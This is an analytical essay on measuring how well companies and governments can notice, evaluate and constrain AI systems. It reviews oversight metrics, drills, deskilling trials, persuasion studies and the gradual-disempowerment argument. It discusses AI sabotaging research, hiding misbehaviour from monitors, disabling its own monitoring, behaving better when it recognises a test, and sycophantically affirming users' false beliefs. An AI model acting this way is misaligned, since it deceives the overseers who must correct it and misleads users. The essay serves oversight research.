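Chan and colleagues look for changes in how much oversight AI research needs rather than specifying an absolute level, because people disagree about how to weigh safety against cost and speed. If AI systems begin to make more mistakes or take higher-stakes decisions, the need has risen, whatever its level was before. Six of their metrics relate most directly to correction.

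| Metric | What a company would record | Feasibility, as rated by Chan and colleagues | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight red-teaming | How often its monitoring catches an AI system that it has told to sabotage work in a test environment | Low to moderate | Says nothing about how often models attempt sabotage unprompted |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | How much AI influenced decisions such as launching a training run, and what oversight it received | Low to moderate | Staff judge this themselves and may understate AI's role |
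| Researchers' time | How much of it goes on reviewing AI's work | Moderate | Time spent is a poor guide to the quality of a review |
| Oversight retrospectives | The share of AI-generated work that proves defective, by type of review and date of discovery | Low to moderate | Defects that nobody finds don't count |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to sabotage real research or hide misbehaviour | Low to moderate | Systems may avoid detection |
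| Permission lists | What AI systems may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Practice may differ from the written rules |

The retrospectives come closest to measuring the gap itself. Suppose AI systems write 1,000 changes to a company's code each month, and 4% are faulty. Staff have time to review 500 changes and catch three quarters of the faults in those, so they catch 15 of the 40 faults and 25 get through. If AI output doubles while the staff stays the same size, there are 80 faults, the reviewers still catch 15, and 65 get through. Doubling the output multiplies the number of missed faults by 2.6, even though the reviewers are as careful and the AI is as accurate as before.

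A real company would know only about the missed faults that later caused problems, so its figures could improve because its oversight was better or because it had stopped looking. Red-teaming helps to tell these apart, since the company knows how many acts of sabotage it ordered and can count how many its monitors caught. Chan and colleagues also recommend reading the metrics together. They would worry more about a rise in both defects and AI's role in important decisions than about either rise alone.

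Many of these metrics are lagging indicators, so by the time one looks alarming, the chance to intervene may be much smaller. Progress may also accelerate while the metrics barely change. For example, if AI has automated every part of research except one that people still do slowly, automating that last part could speed up the whole process.

Companies would collect most of this data about themselves, and could understate how much they have automated if they feared government intervention. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations run the surveys or verify the results, and that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect trade secrets, but could also hide a single company whose oversight had failed. If four companies caught 90% of sabotage attempts and a fifth caught 10%, the average would be 74%, which might seem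 tolerable.

The larger limitation, which Chan and colleagues acknowledge, is that their metrics leave out matters beyond AI research, such as how fast regulators adapt. A developer could close its own oversight gap completely while everyone outside remained unable to correct it.

### Measuring whole countries

Research on gradual disempowerment, the feared step-by-step loss of human influence, has produced indicators for society as a whole. In the economy, researchers could track AI's share of national output separately from the shares of labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. In culture, they could track how much widely consumed material people still create. In politics, they could study how complex laws have become, as a rough guide to whether people can understand them, and how much officials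 rely on AI to draft and apply laws.

These indicators would be useful background for judging correction capacity, but they are hard to interpret. Laws were complicated long before AI. A minister who uses AI for half of her decisions may have lost influence, or she may have gained it because she can now examine what her department sends her. To tell the difference, someone would have to see what happens when she rejects the AI's advice. Nobody knows at what level any of these indicators becomes dangerous.

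Governments already have several international datasets on AI and technology. Tran examined three of them, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank:

- The OECD's index scores 38 countries on research, infrastructure, skills, policy and international co-operation. For 2024, the United States scored 0.87 on policy, about twice the median of 0.44.
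- The IMF's index measures how prepared countries are to adopt AI. For 2023, it gives the United States 0.77, France 0.70 and China 0.64.
- The World Bank publishes long series on research and technology. They show, for instance, that the number of researchers per million people in China rose from about 1,080 in 2013 to 2,107 in 2023.

None of these figures measures whether anyone can correct a decision. The OECD's policy score reflects conditions that may help, but Tran notes that an authority's response to a well-founded complaint can't be judged from the legal framework. The data are also old by the standards of frontier AI. Between the end of 2023 and December 2026, capability would have doubled about nine times if it doubled every four months, or about five times if it doubled every seven.

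Tran uses a balance to explain why resources are a poor proxy for capacity. The change in an institution's retained capability equals the share of incoming opportunities that it converts into lasting ability, minus the ability it loses. An agency that trains 100 evaluators a year, keeps 20 of them and loses 15 experienced ones gains five. One that trains 50, keeps 25 and loses ten gains 15. An index that counted training places would wrongly rank the first agency higher. Tran assigns no numbers to any country, because nobody has collected the figures on conversion and loss.

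Tran recommends tracing individual cases instead. A researcher would establish when a problem became visible, whether information about it left the organisation where the problem arose, whether people could object without retaliation, how the responsible authority replied, and what changed. The sample should include systems that an authority decided to keep after a proper review. This is slow, but researchers would probably learn more about correction from ten well-documented cases than from another national index.

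### Two formal models

Formal models might seem to offer a shortcut to a single number. Sienicki and Sienicki define a capability–control gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is the capability of AI systems to cause serious consequences at time t. C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap between them widens.

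Control can be subtracted from capability only if both have the same unit, and Sienicki and Sienicki say that neither has an agreed measure. Suppose capability were set at 40, for a time horizon of 40 hours, and control at 50 on a scale devised by experts. The gap would be −10, which looks safe. Measuring the same horizon in minutes would raise capability to 2,400 and the gap to 2,350, even though only the unit had changed.

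Growth rates can be compared without a common unit, but they don't show how far evaluators have fallen behind. If the time horizon grows eightfold in a year while the number of evaluators doubles, better tools might let each evaluator do far more, or a new kind of deception might make most of the evaluators' work useless.

The oversight gap is better defined in this respect because both of its terms concern oversight. For a particular task, both could be measured in the same unit. For example, one term could be the number of risky actions that need a competent review, and the other the number that get one.

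Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe. They treat G(t) as a way to organise questions rather than as a measurement, which is the right use for it. They use it to ask under what conditions the safeguards around a given system stop providing enough evidence, constraint and opportunity to intervene, and an evaluator can investigate that without computing G.

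The other model does have numbers. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that governments attend to visible crises and neglect slow structural risks. As they delegate more decisions to AI, people lose the ability to contest what it recommends. In slightly simplified notation, the model is

C(t+1) = C(t) × [1 − δ·g(t) − α·u(t)]

where C is the human capacity to contest and change AI recommendations, and g is the share of decisions that institutions delegate to AI. The term u equals 1 in a year when people leave the capacity unused, and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ, the yearly erosion from delegation, at 8% and α, the yearly loss from disuse, at 9%. If institutions delegated everything and never used their own judgement, they would lose 17% of their remaining capacity each year, and half of it in less than four years.

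In Sahoo's simulations, correction capacity falls below a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. This takes 40 to 50 years with lower rates and 8 to 12 years with higher rates. A range of 8 to 50 years is too wide for planning, and the evidence for the rates is weaker than that range suggests.

Sahoo takes the 8% rate of loss from studies of other settings, including manufacturers that outsourced work, prison privatisation in Britain and contracting at the Pentagon. Organisations could plausibly forget how to do what they pay others to do. But a regulator that uses AI to read safety reports differs in many ways from a prison service that hands its prisons to a contractor, and there is no particular reason to expect the same rate.

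Some of the conversions are also wrong. Sahoo cites a monthly loss of 10% to 15% in people's accuracy at correcting AI, and derives a yearly rate of 10% to 15%. Monthly losses of that size would compound to between 72% and 86% a year. Sahoo makes the same mistake in the estimate for disuse, converting monthly losses of up to 20% into a yearly rate of about 8% to 12%. One source for that estimate is a 2009 psychology article, *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which is an odd basis for a claim about how institutions lose skills over years.

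Sahoo also tests the idea against the US federal budget, and reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86% to 52% of total federal spending. These figures can't all be right. If $92 billion were 52% of the budget, the federal government would have spent about $177 billion in 2024, but it spent trillions. The percentages could only describe a much narrower category of spending. Even correct figures would be weak evidence about AI, which played very little part in federal decisions for most of those years.

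Sahoo says that the decline ends in the same place under all three sets of rates, and that this should give policymakers confidence. But the equation guarantees this result because it has no term for rebuilding, so capacity can fall or stay level but never rise. Suppose institutions restored a fixed amount each year, equal to 5% of the original capacity. Even with complete delegation and disuse, capacity would then settle at about 29% of its starting level (0.05 ÷ 0.17) instead of falling to zero. If they restored 17% a year, it would not fall at all.

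The indicators Sahoo suggests are more useful than the model. They include how long experts stay in prevention jobs, how often people challenge AI recommendations, and whether institutions can still coordinate without AI. A change in any of these could have an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one. For example, people may challenge fewer recommendations because they have given up, or because the recommendations have improved. But researchers could start tracking these indicators now, without assuming anything about a point of no return.

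### A scorecard, and how drills could fill it

A short scorecard of observable facts would be more useful than a single index. It should have separate lines for noticing, evaluating and constraining, and for whether the capacity is likely to last. Averaging the lines would be a mistake, because correction fails if any of the first three is missing. A country that scored 1 for noticing, 1 for evaluating and 0 for constraining would average 0.67 on those three but correct nothing.

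Eight indicators would cover the main parts of correction capacity. The table applies them to the United States and the United Kingdom, with blanks where no figure is available.

| Part | Indicator | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Median time from the start of a serious incident until a responsible authority hears of it | Blank | Blank |
| Noticing | Share of serious incidents that the developer reports before anyone else reveals them | Blank; in the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed it first | Blank |
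| Evaluating | Share of frontier models, including internal ones, that outsiders test before use | Blank; CAISSI, then called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of its 2026 agreements | Blank; AISI studied more than 30 systems in its first two years |
| Evaluating | Share of deliberately planted faults that inspectors identify | Blank | Blank |
| Constraining | Time from an order to its confirmed effect in an unannounced drill | Blank | Blank |
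| Constraining | Share of serious findings that led to a confirmed change | Blank; OpenAI says it fixed the flaws in its working safeguards that METR and Redwood found, but they had not verified this | Blank; AISI changed the security of its own test systems after agents acted against real targets |
| Lasting | Vacancies and turnover among technical staff | Rates blank; CAISSI had no permanent leader in November 2026 | Blank |
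| Lasting | Legal basis and guaranteed funding of the main testing body | Not yet permanent in June 2026, when OpenAI asked Congress to make it so | AISI exists by ministerial decision, and its mandate changed twice in 15 months |

The table contains counts but no national rate for noticing, evaluating or constraining in either country, and a count without a total can mislead. Forty evaluations would be excellent coverage if developers had built 45 frontier models, but poor coverage if they had built 400 versions that needed testing. Outsiders can't determine the total because some models exist only inside companies.

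Tran argues, in comparing countries, that missing evidence leaves a capacity unresolved and doesn't show that it is absent. Blanks in the table therefore can't be counted as zeros, and the table can't rank the two countries. It does suggest that they have different weaknesses. AISI has a solid record of testing but can't compel a developer to change anything. American authorities can take developers to court, but their testing body is in a less settled state.

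Drills could provide several of the missing measurements without a real disaster. A regulator and a company's board might agree to plant a harmless fault in a copy of the company's systems, without telling the staff who are supposed to find it. Observers would record when somebody noticed the fault, when an evaluator received the right logs, when a person with authority decided, and when the restriction took effect. Someone outside the company would then confirm that the agent had lost its access. Because the observers know when the fault began, they can measure all of L.

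Suppose a country runs 20 such drills. Staff notice 16 of the planted faults, evaluators judge 12 of those correctly, and an authority constrains the system in time in six. The results give a measured version of the chain:

P = 16/20 × 12/16 × 6/12 = 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.30

The country corrects 30% of the planted faults and is weakest at constraining. But 20 drills are too few for a precise estimate. Noticing the fault in 16 of them gives a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94% for the true rate of noticing, so a result of 14 or 18 next year would not be good evidence of a trend.

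Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones, because people invented them. An AI system that recognises a drill might behave better than usual, as models sometimes do in other tests. Evaluators should therefore compare good results with real incidents. The drills are too easy if a country catches 80% of its planted faults but victims still discover most of the real ones.

### Gaming the numbers and reading the blanks

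Once a number affects a company's reputation or an agency's budget, people have a reason to improve it in the easiest way they can. A company can shorten its reporting time by counting from the day its lawyers agree that an incident occurred. An agency can raise the share of its findings that lead to a change by concentrating on small faults that developers will fix without argument. If nine of its ten findings concern minor bugs and the tenth concerns an AI agent that can disable its own monitoring, a 90% success rate could mean that the developer ignored the only serious one.

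Some measurement problems are easy to prevent. Scorers should measure response time from the start of the incident, even if investigators can only estimate the date. They should report serious findings separately, and someone other than the developer should assign the severity before anyone knows whether the developer will act. A later retest would show whether the change worked. Scorers should also record reasoned decisions to leave a system unchanged, so that evaluators don't feel pressure to demand a change every time.

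Institutions can game procedures as well as numbers. Sahoo uses the term "legitimacy laundering" for a formal channel through which an institution accepts people's objections but hardly ever acts on them, while appearing accountable. A scorecard that gave credit for having an appeals process would reward this. A scorecard that measured how many appeals succeeded, and included checks on a sample of the refusals, would be much harder to game.

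Missing data can mislead as badly as manipulated data. Suppose evaluators report 100 serious findings, and developers disclose the outcomes of only 40, of which 30 led to a change. The developers can claim that 75% of findings led to a change, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the other 60 did, to 90%, if all of them did. An accurate scorecard would report that full range. This would also give a careful developer a reason to disclose more, because withholding outcomes would no longer keep its reported rate high.

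If the details must stay confidential, an auditor could still publish the rate, the number of cases used to calculate it and the number excluded, so that readers can judge how much to trust the rate.

A scorecard should also count formal powers separately from actual corrections. A law that authorises a recall shows only that officials may order one. A drill can show that the order would reach the right engineers and that the system would stop. A real case shows more, if someone can trace it from the first evidence through the decision to a remedy that worked. The European Commission can order a model's withdrawal from the market, but by early December 2026 it had used only its power to request information. It should therefore get full marks for authority, with the entry for demonstrated correction left blank.

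The blank may mean only that the institution has had no occasion to use the power. That explanation becomes less plausible the longer the power goes unused while incidents accumulate. Drills matter most for unused powers, because they can show whether a power works before anyone needs it.

The share of outside findings that led to a change should exclude voluntary actions, such as OpenAI's training pause of August 2026, unless an outside finding prompted them. The best evidence that outsiders can constrain a developer would be a documented case in which the developer disagreed with an outside body, lost the dispute and changed its system.

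## How more capable systems may weaken those who check them

A country that scores well on AI oversight could later become worse at it without cutting a budget or repealing a law, because AI had weakened the people and institutions that check it. Inspectors who rely on AI may lose their own skills, and agencies may receive more code and paperwork than they can read. Persuasive systems may sway the people who are supposed to judge them. Governments that depend less on their citizens' work may listen to them less. Clinical trials provide evidence about some of these concerns, while others rest mostly on argument.

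### Loss of skill

People who use AI for a task may practise the task less or pay less attention, and so lose skill and miss more of the AI's mistakes. Researchers have tested this directly in medicine, where they can count what doctors find with and without AI.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and then used it in only some examinations. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. According to Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to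 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Something other than lost skill could explain the drop. The study compared patients from two periods, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove the differences between them. Budzyń and colleagues also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so the doctors may have just worked faster. According to The Hospitalist, the fall was largest at centres that had started with the highest detection rates. The researchers took this to mean that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable, but chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre that happened to have three unusually good months would probably have done worse in the next three anyway.

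A later trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped, and measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards | Odds of a find afterwards, relative to before (95% interval) |
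|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors appeared to keep part of their gain from AI mostly because of who did the examinations. Three of the seven, who had found the least to begin with, performed only 14 to 25 each in the last phase. The remaining gain disappears once the calculation allows for differences between doctors.

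The two studies conflict less than they seem to. An odds ratio of 0.8 would fit the confidence intervals for experienced doctors in both countries. The Norwegian count also left out polyps under 5 mm. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which many of the extra polyps found with such software were that small. So if doctors became worse at finding only small polyps, the decline could appear in the Polish results but not the Norwegian ones. That would also fit the Polish finding that doctors detected advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, about as often as before.

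Zhou mentions an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the image when the software was on. People may therefore search less actively when a machine is searching too, though the experiment didn't test whether this continues once the machine is off. Training with AI might even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that it improved trainees' later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors.

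People can also fail to catch an AI's mistakes without having lost any skill. Sánchez reports that doctors reading scans became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or overlooked a cancer, and that bad advice misled even physicians trained in how AI works. For oversight, this may be more urgent than the loss of skill, since it could affect inspectors on their first day with a new tool. Most of these studies were small or not randomised, so the size of the effect in everyday practice is uncertain.

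An evaluator reading an AI agent's logs, like a doctor looking for adenomas, searches a long and mostly uneventful record for rare signs of trouble. The evaluator might lose more skill than the Polish doctors, who still did many examinations unaided, because an evaluator could hand all log-reading to AI for a year. Some lost skills don't matter, though. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. A lost skill matters for correction if people need it to tell when the AI is wrong.

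A lasting loss of skill among people who check AI is plausible but unproven. The evidence for it is one observational study whose results have other credible explanations, and one prospective trial found no loss. There is somewhat better evidence that people follow wrong advice from a machine.

### More than people can read

AI systems can produce code, research and paperwork faster than people can review them. Reviewers then check a smaller share or let other AI systems do the checking, and over time fewer people understand the work well enough to tell whether the checks are any good.

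The imbalance already exists inside the leading companies. Anthropic, for example, has 30,000 agents, while humans there review about 30 summaries a week.

AI may leave public bodies with more submissions than their officials can read. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026, that public administration has always relied on the effort of writing an appeal or a comment to keep the number manageable. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local offices with requests for records without using advanced tools, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. With AI, one person can write thousands of distinct and plausible submissions with almost no effort, and agencies often have a legal duty to process every one.

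A developer under investigation could do the same, deliberately or by accident. Suppose a regulator asks for safety records and receives 100,000 pages. Twenty people each reading 50 pages a day would need 100 working days to finish, which is longer than one doubling time.

The regulator could use AI to sort the pages, but any errors and biases would matter a great deal because the sorting determines what staff see. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that overloaded agencies may instead introduce more complex forms or charge for faster handling. Large companies would cope easily with either, but an engineer with an inconvenient observation might give up.

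People can oversee an AI system even when it produces too much for them to read in full. A tax office audits a small share of returns and still catches enough cheating to deter some other taxpayers from trying it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish between correcting single outputs as they appear and studying results in bulk to find out whether a system needs retraining or redesign. Bulk oversight copes much better with growing output, but it works badly for rare, severe faults, since an agent that disables its monitoring once in 100,000 actions would hardly affect an average.

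Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, similar to the fictional oversight that Kasneci and Kasneci describe. A reviewer who approves 400 AI-written changes a day probably has the power to reject any of them but little time to understand each one.

The best case for letting AI take over part of the checking comes from breast cancer screening. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, about 106,000 women had their scans read either by two people, as usual, or with AI support. AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds, a rough measure of what the readers had missed, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, so the lighter workload did not lead to more missed cancers.

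That last count made the result trustworthy, but an equivalent is hard to get for frontier AI. A missed cancer eventually causes symptoms, whoever read the scan, whereas a hidden flaw in a model's training code might never become apparent, or might only do so when the model has a great deal of power.

AI helped much less with open-ended judgement. Sánchez found one randomised trial of this, in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, even though the model alone scored 92%. Deciding whether a developer's safety argument holds up is more like diagnosis than like reading scans.

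AI reviewers can help staff catch more faults, but they can also hide faults from them. At the imaginary company from the discussion of measurement, AI writes 1,000 changes a month, 40 of them faulty, and staff can review 500, catching 15 of the faults. Suppose an AI reviewer reads all 1,000 changes and passes on the 200 that look most suspicious, including 32 of the faulty ones. If staff still catch three quarters of the faults they see, they catch 24 while reviewing 200 changes instead of 500.

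Another eight faults are among the 800 changes that the AI reviewer cleared and nobody checks. These could be the most serious if the reviewer shares the author's blind spots. Staff could use some of the time they saved to read 50 randomly chosen cleared changes each month. They would have only about a 32% chance of catching a hidden fault in any one month, but about a 90% chance over six months. That helps with a recurring weakness, but it is far too slow if a single hidden fault could do irreparable harm.

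AI assistance therefore seems to strengthen oversight when the task is narrow, people can confirm what the AI flags, and someone keeps checking a sample of what it doesn't flag. It weakens oversight when people treat the absence of a flag as proof that nothing is wrong. Sánchez suggests that doctors form their own view before they see the AI's. This would also suit evaluators, though it would save less time.

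The growth in volume is the best-supported part of this mechanism. It is less certain how much understanding people lose as a result, because that depends on how each organisation arranges its checks.

### Influence on judgement

An AI could persuade even an overseer with plenty of skill and time to make the wrong decision. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., AISI and the University of Oxford, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

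Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 900 people, in which GPT-4 had some demographic information about the participants it argued with. Access to this information raised the odds that they agreed with the model by more than 80%. An increase of 80% would raise the share who agreed from 50% to about 64%.

Such experiments are good evidence that AI can change individual minds, but much weaker evidence that it can sway regulators. An official deciding whether to halt a training run usually has colleagues who disagree, a file of evidence and a superior to answer to, and can take a week to decide. Giving money to a charity is also a smaller step than overlooking a danger. A system that can persuade people will not necessarily try to persuade its overseers, although models that already cheat in tests would have a reason to.

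Institutions may be more exposed to small influences that all point the same way. Suppose nine members of a committee each have a 60% chance of judging a case correctly. If they judge independently, the majority is right about 73% of the time. If they all adopt the answer of the same AI model, which is also right 60% of the time, the committee does no better than a single member. This can happen without any manipulation, and the decision looks as convincing as before because all nine members still sign it.

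Sharma and colleagues studied influence outside the laboratory, in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead users to believe false things about the world, adopt moral judgements that weren't their own, or act against their values. An automated tool rated the conversations so the researchers didn't have to read private chats.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in this sample. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some, Claude confirmed people's elaborate beliefs that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users seem to have sent unchanged. A few users later regretted sending them, and some of them said the messages hadn't really been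 their own.

Two other findings are more worrying for oversight than the rates. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average, so a company that trains its models to please users could unintentionally make the problem worse. The share of such conversations also appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether this was because of a change in the models, the users or who leaves ratings.

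The study measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, because a chat seldom reveals what someone does afterwards. It covered single conversations with one company's product, and two of its four researchers work for that company. Its main limitation is that it covered consumers, so it can't be used to estimate how often AI assistants mislead inspectors, and work conversations may well be safer than personal ones. It does suggest that agencies have reason to watch for staff who prefer an assistant that agrees with them. For example, an inspector who already thinks a model is safe would find an assistant more helpful if it agreed.

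There is strong evidence that AI can influence individuals, but little that it has distorted the judgement of an oversight institution.

### Seven ways to weaken a democracy's feedback

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues treat government as a loop in which citizens send demands and information, institutions turn these into decisions, and the public responds to the results. They describe seven ways AI could damage the loop, and claim that all seven are already visible to some degree. The last column of the table gives a rough judgement of which part of correction each one would harm most.

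| Failure mode | What happens | Would better-behaved models prevent it? | Part of correction most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenisation | Many people rely on a few similar models, so public debate contains fewer ways of seeing a problem | Partly | Noticing |
| Belief reinforcement | Personalised assistants harden what each user already thinks | Partly | Evaluating |
| Congested bureaucracy | AI-written submissions overwhelm officials | No | Noticing |
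| Epistemic flood | Making plausible content costs far less than checking it | No | Evaluating |
| Unauditable authority | Opaque AI makes too many decisions for anyone to review | It would help | Evaluating |
| Normative centralisation | Governments buy AI that carries its developer's values, and so hand over part of their authority | Partly | Constraining |
| Power concentration | AI replaces people's work and participation, so citizens have less leverage | No | Constraining |

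The third column is the most useful part of the analysis. A flood of submissions would overwhelm an office of ten people even if every submission were honest, polite and accurate. Developers could therefore solve every problem of model behaviour without solving this one.

The claim that all seven are already visible is weaker for some than for others. As evidence of the flood of content, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters in January 2024. The calls cost almost nothing to make, but investigators in several states had to trace them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also cite a faked 2022 video of Ukraine's president, but people quickly recognised it as false, and the paper concedes that it was made before such tools were widely available.

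### Loss of leverage

Power concentration is the central concern of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that it could happen without any AI system plotting against people. A state funded by taxes on wages has to keep its workers reasonably healthy, educated and content, because it can't fund itself or run its offices without them. If AI did most of the work and the state relied on taxes from AI profits, it would have less reason to look after its citizens, and they could put less pressure on it by withholding their labor or taxes.

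Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century. Suppose a state taxes wages and profits at the same rate, so about 60% of its revenue comes from wages. If half the workforce went on strike, the state would lose about 30% of its revenue in wage taxes alone. If AI had cut labour's share to 20%, the state would lose only 10%, and AI might be able to do the strikers' jobs.

The full argument has six premises, which differ a good deal in strength.

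| Premise | What supports it | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people today, but nothing guarantees that they will | Governments have taken away rights and property within a few years | Few people would dispute it |
| They serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought | Consumers account for about 70% of US economic output | Nobody has seen a society without this dependence, so it is hard to say how much it matters |
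| As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence decline | A strike has little force if AI can do the work | Votes and legal rights may outlast economic dependence |
| Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI will pursue them more effectively | Users approve of some conversations that may mislead them | Laws can change what a system rewards |
| Losses in one area spread to others | Companies can turn profits into political influence, and influence into further profits | Losses can also provoke resistance |
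| People end up unable to influence what happens, perhaps for good | It follows if the other five hold and nothing reverses the process | It is a forecast about a society unlike any so far |

The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since few of them work and parties still compete hard for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in countries that depend on other people's labour, and that the rules protecting pensioners developed under that condition. Neither side can settle this with present data, because every country still needs workers.

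Four pressures would drive the change, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Firms that hand decisions to AI may outcompete those that insist on human approval. Companies can copy an AI system far more easily than they can train a person. Governments tax and regulate human labour much more heavily than AI. People also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over. This last pressure could affect oversight early. A student who expects machines to do all code review has little reason to learn it, so human reviewers could become scarce before machines are good enough to replace them.

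As AI systems become more capable, a society's ability to constrain them is more at risk than its ability to notice or evaluate them. Officials restrain powerful companies partly because voters and workers can punish them if they don't. California is an early and mixed example. Its budget surplus owes much to AI investment, but its attorney general sued OpenAI anyway. The state still needs its voters, and a government that needed AI companies more than its citizens might not have sued.

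The philosopher Jedlička (2026) makes the most detailed objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that such scenarios leave out how societies react. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, feedback only makes things worse, as money buys influence that brings more money. Jedlička points out that feedback also counteracts harm, because people who lose jobs or status interpret what is happening to them, blame someone and organise. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection from AI. Many of the workers threatened by AI are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

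Jedlička also doubts that the change would be uniform. The European Union has stronger labour protection and social security than the United States, and China's Communist Party tightly controls how companies use AI. Countries may therefore change in different ways, and some may reverse course.

This is a good criticism of the idea that people would become powerless without a fight, but it is less convincing as reassurance. Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. The Chinese example shows that a state can keep control of AI, but not that citizens can keep control of the state. Resistance also works best while workers still have something to withhold, so its timing matters as much as its strength.

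Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. They consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and reply that each remedy depends on something that is also under pressure. For instance, citizens might use the state to protect their economic position, but companies would be using their growing wealth to influence the state. This explains why resistance would be difficult, but not why it would fail everywhere and permanently, as the final premise requires.

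Jedlička expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form one bloc and people harmed by AI to form an opposing one. He also thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could alone cause a sudden break in society. Conflict between the blocs might finally give governments the will to constrain developers, but it might also destroy the trust people need to evaluate the evidence together.

The gradual disempowerment argument is a serious hypothesis. Its premise that people's influence rests partly on being needed is quite likely true, but its conclusion that they would lose that influence permanently is much less certain.

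### Whether AI destroys institutions or can help them

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". They argue that the damage follows from how AI works, regardless of who uses it or why. They say AI systems erode expertise, cut short decision-making and isolate people from one another, while institutions such as courts, universities and the press depend on expertise, open argument and cooperation.

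The first two charges match the mechanisms of skill and volume, and the third adds the loss of ordinary contact between colleagues, through which institutions partly correct themselves. When a junior inspector asks a senior one about a strange result, the junior learns something and the senior hears about the result. If the junior asks an AI system instead, the answer may be better and faster, but the senior inspector never finds out. An agency could lose much of its ability to notice problems this way, even if no single answer gets worse.

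Andrew Perlman challenges Hartzog and Silbey's comparison in a response that Jotwell dates to January 29, 2026. According to the abstract reprinted in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, he thinks they implicitly compare AI with institutions as they ought to be, when real courts, universities and newspapers often fall well short of that ideal and AI might sometimes improve them.

Perlman's question matters a great deal for AI oversight. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in found their AI tools unreliable, but without them they would have left most of the records unread. The fair comparison is between an investigation with flawed AI help and a much smaller one without it.

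There is also evidence that AI can improve how institutions do their jobs. Swedish screening clinics that used AI found more cancers with less work. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who are mostly worried about AI, describe online platforms that use statistical methods to group people's opinions and find points of agreement. Participants vote on short statements instead of submitting essays, so these platforms are harder to flood than an open call for comments. An AI assistant could also explain an opponent's argument in terms the user finds persuasive, although companies may have little commercial reason to build one that does.

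These examples show that AI does not degrade every institution that uses it. But it may do so by default when managers adopt it to save money and nobody checks what the staff can still do without it. The Swedish trial had a fixed task, an outside measure of missed cancers and researchers who would have reported a decline, but most offices that buy an AI system have none of these.

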